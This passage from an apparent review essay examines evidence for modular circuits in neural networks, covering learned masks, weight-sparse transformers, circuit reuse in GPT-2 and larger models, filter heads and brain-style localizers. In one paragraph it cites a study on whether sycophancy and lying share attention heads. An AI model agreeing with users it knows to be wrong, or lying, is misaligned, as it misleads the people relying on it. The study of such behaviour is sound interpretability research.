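They concluded that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. This assumes that the mask keeps the weights the network normally uses for the restricted examples. But the penalty favors the smallest set of weights that works. If a network contains both a general rule and a shortcut that uses fewer weights and works on the restricted examples, the search may keep only the shortcut.

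The final experiments used image classifiers with ten classes. Masks trained on nine classes lowered accuracy on the missing one by 40 to 60% in a small network, and by up to almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. When the mask was trained without aeroplanes, the network often labelled them as birds or ships, probably because all three appear against blue backgrounds. These results suggest that each class has some weights of its own. However, training on nine classes also favours masks that lower the score of the tenth, because it is never the right answer. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from suppressing that class instead of removing weights used only for it.

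### Steps within a single task

The additions and multiplications were separate tasks, each with its own correct answers during training. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (*Break It Down*, 2023) looked for modules that perform intermediate steps of one task. In their Inside-Contact task, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick the image that breaks this rule.

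A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "contact" separately and combining the results. It could also compare each image with a stored template for the combination. To look for an "inside" module, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on a version of the task where only "inside" mattered. They then tested it on examples where the odd image failed just one of the two conditions. If the network checks the conditions in separate modules, accuracy should follow this pattern:

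| Network | Odd image fails only "inside" | Odd image fails only "contact" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | High | High |
| "Inside" subnetwork alone | High | Low |
| Network without that subnetwork | Low | High |

If it uses a template, there should be no difference between the two columns.

They tested two image networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, on this task and two others that involved the number of shapes. They excluded a vision transformer because it didn't reach the required 90% accuracy on any of the tasks. They also tested BERT-Small, a small language model, on sentences where, for example, the subject and verb both had to be singular.

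For all 16 combinations of network, task and step, the subnetwork did better on its own step than on the other. Removing the subnetwork gave less consistent results. The difference between the steps was statistically significant in three of six cases for ResNet50, two of six for Wide ResNet50 and three of four for BERT-Small. In ResNet50, both steps of the task combining "inside" and number seemed to have modules, but neither step of the task combining "inside" and contact gave a significant result. In the task combining number and contact, the contact step seemed to have a small module, while the number step seemed to be spread more widely through the network.

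Pretraining made the pattern more reliable in BERT-Small, where models that started from pretrained weights showed a clearer difference after removal than models trained from scratch. Pretraining ResNet50 on the task images without labels had no obvious benefit.

Lepori and colleagues searched for subnetworks in a way that favours positive results. For each network and step, they tried 24 combinations of settings, including which layers to mask. Among the combinations that gave a working subnetwork, they chose the one whose subnetwork, when removed, produced the largest predicted difference on validation examples.

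### Could the search create the module?

A more basic objection to every learned mask is that training the mask can create a function that the original network never performed. Suppose an untrained network multiplies its input $x$ by the sum of five random weights: 0.7, −0.4, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.9. The sum is 0.8, so the network outputs $0.8x$. A mask that keeps only 0.7 and 0.3 makes the output exactly $x$. These two weights are sufficient to copy the input, but the intact network never copied it.

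A mask keeps or removes each weight, so a network with a million weights has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible masks. Studies from 2019 and 2020, which Lepori and colleagues cite, found masks that made networks with random weights perform well on real tasks. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the original network contained a module for it.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and again found subnetworks that performed the chosen step better than the other one. When they removed those subnetworks, untrained ResNet50 networks fell to chance on both steps. Untrained BERT-Small networks often remained better at the step whose subnetwork had been removed, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern. The removal test can therefore distinguish trained networks from untrained ones even when the subnetwork test cannot.

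This control supports some of their results but not others. In ResNet50, the removal results did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks for either step of Inside-Contact, or for the number step of the task combining number and contact. So there is no good evidence that ResNet50 had modules for these steps. The comparison also slightly favours the trained networks, because the researchers chose the search settings for those networks and reused them for the untrained ones.

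As another control, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to only the early half or only the later half of a network's layers. If the mask had created a new procedure, the masked layers would probably be incompatible with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little, except when they masked the early layers of a large feedforward network on the double-addition task. A smaller version of that network behaved like the others. The researchers suspect that the large one combined several parallel pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half.

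The objection that the search assembles a new adder out of unrelated weights is weakest for the double-addition LSTM. Removing the weights the search found nearly eliminated one addition and spared the other. If those weights had been unrelated to the network's own adder, removing them should have left that adder working or damaged both additions.

### Training a network to have few connections

Researchers can also make modules easier to isolate by changing how the network learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

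They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their masks select nodes instead of individual weights. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that performs it to a chosen standard when every other node is held at its average activity.

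The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model made the model much worse at the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has positive activation for double marks and negative activation for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which are not part of this circuit.

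Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The intact model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's accuracy, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure of the whole network that had not been used to find the circuit.

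Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with the same ability. For a given total number of parameters, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

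They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to produce the other mark. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a sparse model could help explain an existing dense one.

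### Circuits that the intact model does not use

The random-network objection applies to these circuits too. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than dense models. He then found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed around 10 nodes, so a circuit's size is some indication of whether the function is real, but not a reliable one.

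Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the final pronoun had to match the first. In the examples used to search for circuits, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. The intact model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the original examples. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, because they relied on the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The masks on SCAN may also have relied on a shortcut.

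Some nodes also changed roles. One tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original. A label based on its activity in the pruned model would therefore be wrong for the original model, which is the one being explained.

The rescaling of the residual stream that offsets some of the damage from removing a head also causes part of the problem. When most nodes are gone, it lets the few that remain have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scale at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. Fixing the scale helped circuits handle same-gender names in a larger model but made them worse at it in a smaller one.

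He blames the search for circuits, not the sparse training. He also replaced missing nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he says averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which setting an irrelevant node to any value it normally takes should not change the result.

### Removing weights after training

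Pruning an ordinary network would take less compute than training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning also makes circuits smaller in image transformers, using a search designed to avoid some of these problems. The search limited the effect of rescaling and required each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Removing 70% of the weights and retraining the rest made the wiring about twice as modular, relative to shuffled copies. But the circuit for an average image class grew slightly, from 15.0% of the nodes to between 15.6% and 15.8%. Zhang suggests that training with few weights can organise a computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised differently.

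The same paper convincingly tests whether the original circuits matter. Zhang removed 70% of a model's weights without retraining it, then restored only the missing weights inside one class's circuit. Across 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from random nodes or from other classes' circuits reversed at most 42%. Accuracy on the American alligator class fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored that class's circuit. The search for circuits had used only the undamaged model, so the weights could not have been chosen for their ability to repair this damage.

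A circuit's parts may stop working correctly after pruning even if none of them are removed. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in the circuit for two-name sentences remained, but the name-mover heads now favoured the wrong name, and accuracy was 17.7%.

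A single weight may also serve more than one function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 paper, found that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike weights in a dense model. But it notes that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

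## Do different tasks share the same parts, and does sharing mean a shared function?

The small networks that learned two separate adders had ample capacity for both. A language model, however, performs far more tasks than it has attention heads, so some heads must take part in many tasks. Researchers can measure this sharing by comparing the circuits for different tasks, but a head that belongs to two circuits may perform a different function in each.

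### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. One task used two-name sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and the model always ranked the right name above the other. In the second task, Coloured Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. It always answered with a colour from the list but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

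They used path patching to work backwards from the output and find the heads that mattered at each step.

| Step | Two names | Coloured Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Early heads detect that one name has occurred twice | Largely the same heads detect that the object in the question is also in the list |
| Steer the copying | Three inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name | Three "content gatherer" heads steer later heads towards the right colour |
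| Copy | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Largely the same mover heads copy a colour |
| Suppress | A negative mover head lowers the logit of the repeated name | The negative mover head has little effect |

Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Circuits chosen at random from the model's 384 heads would have shared about two. The exact percentage depends on the cutoff, which kept the top 2% of heads at each step.

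The overlap in GPT-2 Medium was much lower for two other tasks. In the circuit for completing a range of years with a later year, only 3 of the 18 components also belonged to the two-name circuit. In the circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 of the 16 components belonged to both of the original circuits, and all four were mover heads.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to improve the model's performance on Coloured Objects. The inhibition heads were active in this task, but they spread their attention over all three colours instead of picking out the wrong ones. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head to 78.1%.

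The higher accuracy is not strong evidence of a shared circuit by itself, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers should raise accuracy in almost any task. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because the experimenters did not change those heads directly. Their attention to the wrong colours fell and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the two-name circuit predicts. The inhibition heads seem able to steer the mover heads in both tasks, although the unaltered model uses this connection well in only one.

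The same comparison in larger models shows that counting shared heads can miss shared functions. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each task. The two lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several heads on GPT-2 XL's list for the two-name task also behaved as mover heads on Coloured Objects, though they weren't among the ten most important heads for that task. A larger model may have many heads that can do the same job and use different ones for different tasks.

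*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six instruction-following tasks. In all six, attention heads mainly collected and routed information, while neurons mainly stored it or carried out the instruction. Yet the tasks shared few top-ranked heads or neurons. When the experimenters restored 2,000 neurons they had located for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task.

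Researchers can test directly whether different heads do the same job by swapping them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes this test for two circuits that keep track of objects. The experimenters remove a group of heads from one circuit and add the corresponding group from the other. They hold all heads outside this hybrid circuit at their average activity and measure whether the hybrid still gives the right answers. If it does, the two groups are interchangeable for that task, even if they have no heads in common.

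### Combining circuits for string operations

Some tasks are related by design, so researchers know in advance which operations they ought to share. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Given A B C D, for example, "reverse" produces D C B A, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols to produce D B C A, and "echo" repeats the last symbol to produce A B C D D. For each operation, they learned a mask that kept as little of the network's activity as possible and held the rest at its average, while still reproducing the full network's output.

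For the six operations on a single string, each circuit performed its own operation with an accuracy of 86% to 99%. They then tested the circuits on each other's operations. Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number in either circuit. (The 78% for GPT-2 Medium is the same measure.)

| Circuit | Operation tested | Overlap with that operation's circuit | Accuracy |
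|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string | Copy it | 0.27 | 90% |
| Copy | Repeat | 0.27 | 0% |
| Swap | Reverse | 0.42 | 27% |
| Reverse | Swap | 0.42 | 1% |

The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether one could perform the other's operation. The reverse and swap circuits overlapped the most among these six operations, but neither performed the other's operation well. The repeat circuit overlapped less with the copy circuit, yet it copied strings accurately.

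The low accuracies do not prove that the shared neurons worked differently in each operation. When Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit on another operation, they fixed the parts outside the circuit at their average values from the circuit's own operation. These fixed values may contain information about which operation to perform. For instance, the copy circuit mostly kept copying when instructed to swap.

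They also combined circuits by keeping every part that belonged to either one. The repeat circuit performed "echo" with 6% accuracy and the reverse circuit with 0%, but their combination reached 78%. On "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end, the swap circuit had 7% accuracy, the reverse circuit had 0%, and their combination had 33%.

Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as a sign of some modularity. However, the full network can already perform "echo", so adding parts back may restore that ability even if the two circuits don't contribute separate steps. The combination should be compared with the repeat circuit plus a random set of neurons as large as the reverse circuit. The combination also had 10% accuracy on "reverse", compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. If the two circuits were independent modules, combining them should not have caused such a large drop.

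### Shared dynamics in recurrent networks

A network can also reuse a pattern of activity that isn't confined to a clearly separate set of neurons. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for such patterns in recurrent networks trained on 15 tasks (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*). In a typical task, the network receives a direction and must respond towards it or away from it, immediately or after a delay.

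Driscoll and colleagues analysed the networks through their fixed points, which are states of activity that persist as long as the input stays the same. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the network settles at one point on the ring and stays there during the delay. They use the term dynamical motif for a recurring pattern like this that performs a computation.

To check whether two tasks used the same ring, they gradually changed the input that specifies the task and followed the fixed points. For two tasks that required remembering a direction, the ring persisted at every intermediate step. Two category tasks also shared a decision boundary. But the fixed point that mattered for responding immediately towards the cue did not connect smoothly to the one for responding away from it after a delay. Those two tasks seemed to share no motif, although a different route between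 the inputs might have revealed one. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing.

Lesions supported this account. Driscoll and colleagues grouped neurons by the task phases in which they were active, then set one group's output to zero. Removing a group associated with delayed responses impaired only the tasks that included such a response. In the two tasks they examined most closely, this lesion markedly changed the fixed points during the response but not while the network was receiving the direction. Removing a group associated with responding away from the cue barely changed the dynamics of tasks that required responding towards it. After an initial phase of learning, the networks learned new tasks quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had.

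This is stronger evidence of reuse than a list of shared neurons, because the experimenters identified what was shared and which phase of a task should be impaired without it. The groups of neurons were visible only in networks whose activity could not be negative. Networks that allowed negative activity had similar motifs, but these did not line up with individual neurons, so counting shared neurons would have missed them.

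### Circuits that recur but are not specific

The language-model experiment on two-name sentences compared only a few tasks. Li and Subramani, who used matched controls in their ablations, compared six: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, two-name sentences, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

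They found circuits with two faster relatives of activation patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between an altered input and the original, which makes false estimates of zero less likely. RelP changes how the gradient passes backwards through the network, in order to estimate the effect of patching more accurately. For each example $i$, the highest-scoring 10% of parts form a circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the parts that appear in at least half of these. Li and Subramani then define

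$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

which is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. This measures how regularly the same parts recur within a task, not whether they do the same job each time. I will call it recurrence to avoid confusion.

To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$, out of a set of tasks $T$, is

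$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing a circuit for another task lowers it by 58 on average. With a gap of only 2 points, the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the other circuits.

| Parts and method | Median recurrence | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
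| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same components recur across examples but are not specific to a task. Neurons are much more task-specific, but few of them recur. Replacing activity with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

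Li and Subramani tried using sparse features instead of neurons, but the features weren't both specific and consistent either. Sparse features come from a second network trained to describe the residual stream as a combination of many learned directions, with only a few active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, average recurrence was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components exceeded 90% on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons, though their circuits needed only a tenth as many parts as neuron circuits.

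Parts that recur across examples may reflect what the examples have in common rather than how the model solves them. In the two-name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across the sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each individual sentence greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentences' shared template, while the features that select a name vary between sentences.

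For each pair of tasks, the researchers separated the components that appeared in both component circuits from those that appeared in only one. For most tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was an exception, because removing the components exclusive to it eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. These models seem to have some components that matter particularly for addition, at least compared with the other five tasks.

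### How much overlap would be expected anyway?

Some of the overlap between component circuits follows from how the search works. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit can include 24 of these components. Under EAP-IG, the circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, however different their tasks. Removing nearly every MLP block would also damage almost any ability.

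The same problem affects the matched control for necessity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, so a random set drawn from outside the circuit cannot contain any MLP blocks. The circuit's necessity score therefore partly measures the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads.

This forced overlap cannot fully explain the low specificity. In the Llama and Qwen models, component circuits shared only about half of their combined parts, yet the average EAP-IG gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Because of the forced overlap, however, chance overlap should be calculated separately for each kind of part. Two random selections of 24 components in Gemma 2 2B would share between two and three, but two random selections of 24 MLP blocks would share about 22.

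*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) measures more carefully whether sycophancy and lying share heads. In a model with $N$ heads, it takes the top $\sqrt{N}$ for each task, so about one head would overlap by chance. It also compares the result with random selections that preserve the number of heads in each layer. A head must rank highly on both tasks when their content differs, and patching must confirm its causal effect. These checks can show that an overlap is not accidental, but two tasks can still use the same head in different ways.

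The circuit found for a task also depends on the search method. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. It is hard to argue that two tasks share a circuit if the shared parts largely disappear under another reasonable search method.

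### Three explanations for shared parts

A model may use the same parts for two tasks because it solves both with the same algorithm. For example, copying a name and copying a colour are similar operations, and the behaviour of GPT-2 Medium's mover heads supports this explanation. Li and Subramani also suggest that models could develop general retrieval operations that help them with unfamiliar tasks. Shared parts would then be a sign of useful generalisation rather than a failure to find the right modules.

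The shared parts may instead do general work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which suggests a general role rather than a task-specific one. Another attended mainly to the body of the prompt, often to digits in addition problems and names in the two-name sentences. It might retrieve relevant information in several tasks, but its attention pattern alone doesn't show what it contributes to the answers.

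A third possibility is that components are too coarse. Two tasks could depend on different neurons in the same MLP block, and ablating the whole block would harm both. Attention heads can also carry several kinds of information. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head used in different tasks often produces different outputs for each. The paper has better evidence of reuse across different prompts for the same task, which shared 73% of the relevant heads on average, and the shared heads also produced the same outputs.

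For the component circuits, the coarseness of the units probably explains much of the result, because the specificity gap rises from 0.7 to 29.4 points when the units are neurons. But tasks could also share real infrastructure, since a task can depend on both general processing and neurons of its own. The low recurrence of neurons does not show that a model uses a new algorithm for every example, because a single algorithm could operate on different information each time, as multiplication does with different numbers. These models were fairly small and the tasks were short, so larger models or longer tasks may give different results.

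Ablation cannot separate these explanations reliably, because under each of them removing a shared component can damage both tasks.

### Moving content between tasks

To show that two tasks use a part for the same function, researchers have to identify the information it carries in one task, insert that information into the other task, and correctly predict the new answer. Showing that the same attention head matters in both tasks isn't enough.

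Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, come close to testing this distinction. They selected eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols, which let them control how often each symbol occurred. They then removed those heads while the model judged which of two states was supported by more written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the same heads influence both tasks. But the activity they patched into the language task came from other language prompts, not the symbolic ones, so, as they acknowledge, the result concerns which heads transfer, not whether their activity has the same content.

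*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) provides a more complete test. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finds items in a list that meet a condition, such as the only fruit. Under 2% of the model's attention heads seemed to carry the condition. These "filter heads" expressed it in their queries and compared it with information about each item in the keys.

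Suppose the source prompt asks for the fruit in one list, and the base prompt asks for the vehicle in another list that also contains a fruit. The experimenters copy the filter heads' queries from the source to the base. If the queries carry the condition "is a fruit", the model should choose the fruit in the base list. That fruit is not the correct answer to either prompt, so copying the source answer would not produce it.

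The model ranked the predicted item highest in 86% of cases. It still did so in 80% of cases when the source list contained no fruit, so the queries were not just storing an answer. The same number of random heads never produced the predicted choice. Sen Sharma and colleagues also moved queries between languages and list formats, and the predicted choice remained common.

Heads selected using categories of objects worked for people's professions in 84% of cases, for the countries of landmarks in 58%, and for nationalities in 50%, but for rhyming words in only 4%. They therefore seem to handle conditions that depend on meaning, not every way of filtering a list.

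Attention heads found for one kind of selection generally worked for others, such as choosing the first or last matching item. Moving the heads' queries into or out of those two tasks was much less successful, probably because the queries combine the condition with information about which task to perform. So two tasks can use the same heads in similar ways even if the heads' activity can't be swapped between them.

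Removing the filter heads cut accuracy on the four selection tasks to between 0.4% and 22.5%, while removing random heads left it at 97% or higher. Without the filter heads, the model still achieved about 90% on counting and 99% on checking whether a matching item existed. There is good evidence that the model reuses the filter heads for selection, but not that it needs them for every task that involves filtering.

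These experiments also suggest which controls a reuse test needs. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses source prompts that follow the same rule but contain entirely different tokens, so if patching still improves the answer, the benefit must not depend on the particular tokens. It also patches an equal number of heads from outside the circuit, and counts an effect as evidence for the circuit only if the matched source does better than both controls. Source prompts with the same tokens but a different rule would be a useful addition, because patching from them should change the answer to follow the new rule.

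A test may succeed for only one way of presenting a task. In most of the filter-head experiments, the list came before the question. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first, moving the queries almost never had the predicted effect. The model could check each item as it read the list and mark the ones that matched. To test this, they gave one item activity from a prompt in which it was the right answer, and gave the other items activity from prompts in which they were wrong answers. When they did this in the early and middle layers, the model consistently chose that one item, even though it satisfied neither of the conditions in the prompts being compared.

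The filter heads still worked to some extent in question-first prompts. When the experimenters moved queries from these prompts into prompts with the question last, the queries had the predicted effect in 40% of cases. The model seems to compute the condition either way, but usually relies on the marks when it has been able to make them. If the experimenters had tested only question-first prompts, they would have missed a reusable part, and with only question-last prompts they would have overestimated how often the model depends on it.

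## Do language models keep separate abilities in separate neurons?

The experiments on reuse compared a handful of narrow tasks. A model might also be divided by broader abilities, with one set of neurons for grammar, another for arithmetic and another for reasoning about people. The human brain is divided roughly this way, with largely separate networks of regions supporting language, formal problems such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about physical events, and reasoning about other people's minds. Injury to the language regions can ruin a person's grammar but leave their logic intact.

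Developers don't assign abilities to separate neurons in an ordinary language model, but training might produce this division, as it has in image recognition. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects had split into two subnetworks, one for each task.

### Methods borrowed from brain scanning

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a localizer, a pair of conditions that differ in the ability of interest. The person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as language regions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter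 Llama model. They ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences, then ablated the highest-ranked units in ten of the models.

Removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, models that had completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" produced gibberish.

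The units clearly matter, but it is less clear that they are specific to language. A model reduced to gibberish would probably fail tests of other abilities too. The random units were also a less strict control than the shuffled changes that Kousar and Zia used. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localizers to select units for demanding reasoning and for social reasoning. Removing the selected units did significantly more damage than removing random ones in only three of the ten models for demanding reasoning and four for social reasoning.

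Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed up these mixed results in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They looked for social units by contrasting ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, and for mathematical units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. Removing the top 1% of units did not damage the matching ability significantly more than removing random units did. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. On all three tests of social reasoning, removing the mathematical units did more damage than removing the social ones.

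Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their contrasts were too narrow, and ten stories is a small sample. But a more basic weakness of localizers is that they select units by what activates them. In the digit networks that Lange and colleagues studied, neurons that responded to similar inputs often affected the output differently.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each made up of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. In one pair, Ali either wins or loses a competition, and the question is how Ali feels. In another, torchlight falls on either charcoal or a shiny knife, and the question is what happens to the light.

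The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, keeping only problems where the model answered both versions correctly. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer at the last position before that answer. For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

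Han and colleagues tested these neurons by intervening on one task's set while the model performed a different task. They replaced the neurons' activity with the same neurons' activity on the other version of the problem. The table gives the average overlap between two tasks' sets (the Jaccard index) and the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
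|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

On average, overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, and the interventions lowered accuracy by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. All six models showed the same pattern. The results show a clear double dissociation between language and the other domains taken together. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

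Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because it supplies 380 of the 580 pairings of one task's neurons with another task in the same domain. If the four domains had equal weight, the within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, which is still far above the loss across domains.

The overlaps are also modest in absolute terms. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share a little under a quarter of their top neurons, so there is no common set that every task in a domain uses. Two tasks in different domains share about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size, so the domains aren't completely separate either.

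The separation is strongest among the highest-ranked neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, intervening on these larger sets lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. Some of this convergence is inevitable as the sets grow, but it still suggests that each domain has a small number of fairly specific neurons and that the rest of the processing relies on neurons that several domains share.

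### Misleading the model or removing the neurons

Replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on the other version of the problem removes evidence for the right answer and inserts evidence for a wrong one. Zero and mean ablation only do the former, at least in intention, and they did much less damage in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Domain | Other version's activity | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
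| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The table gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain. With averages, the loss in other domains was 0.6 points, so the neurons remained fairly specific to their domain. They carry information that can change the answer, but the model has enough information elsewhere to solve most problems without it, especially physical and social ones.

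Intervening on these neurons is a good way to mislead a model about physics without affecting its grammar, but the evidence that physical reasoning depends on them is much weaker. Removing larger sets might produce a bigger effect, as it did for the backups in GPT-2 small, but larger sets were also less specific.

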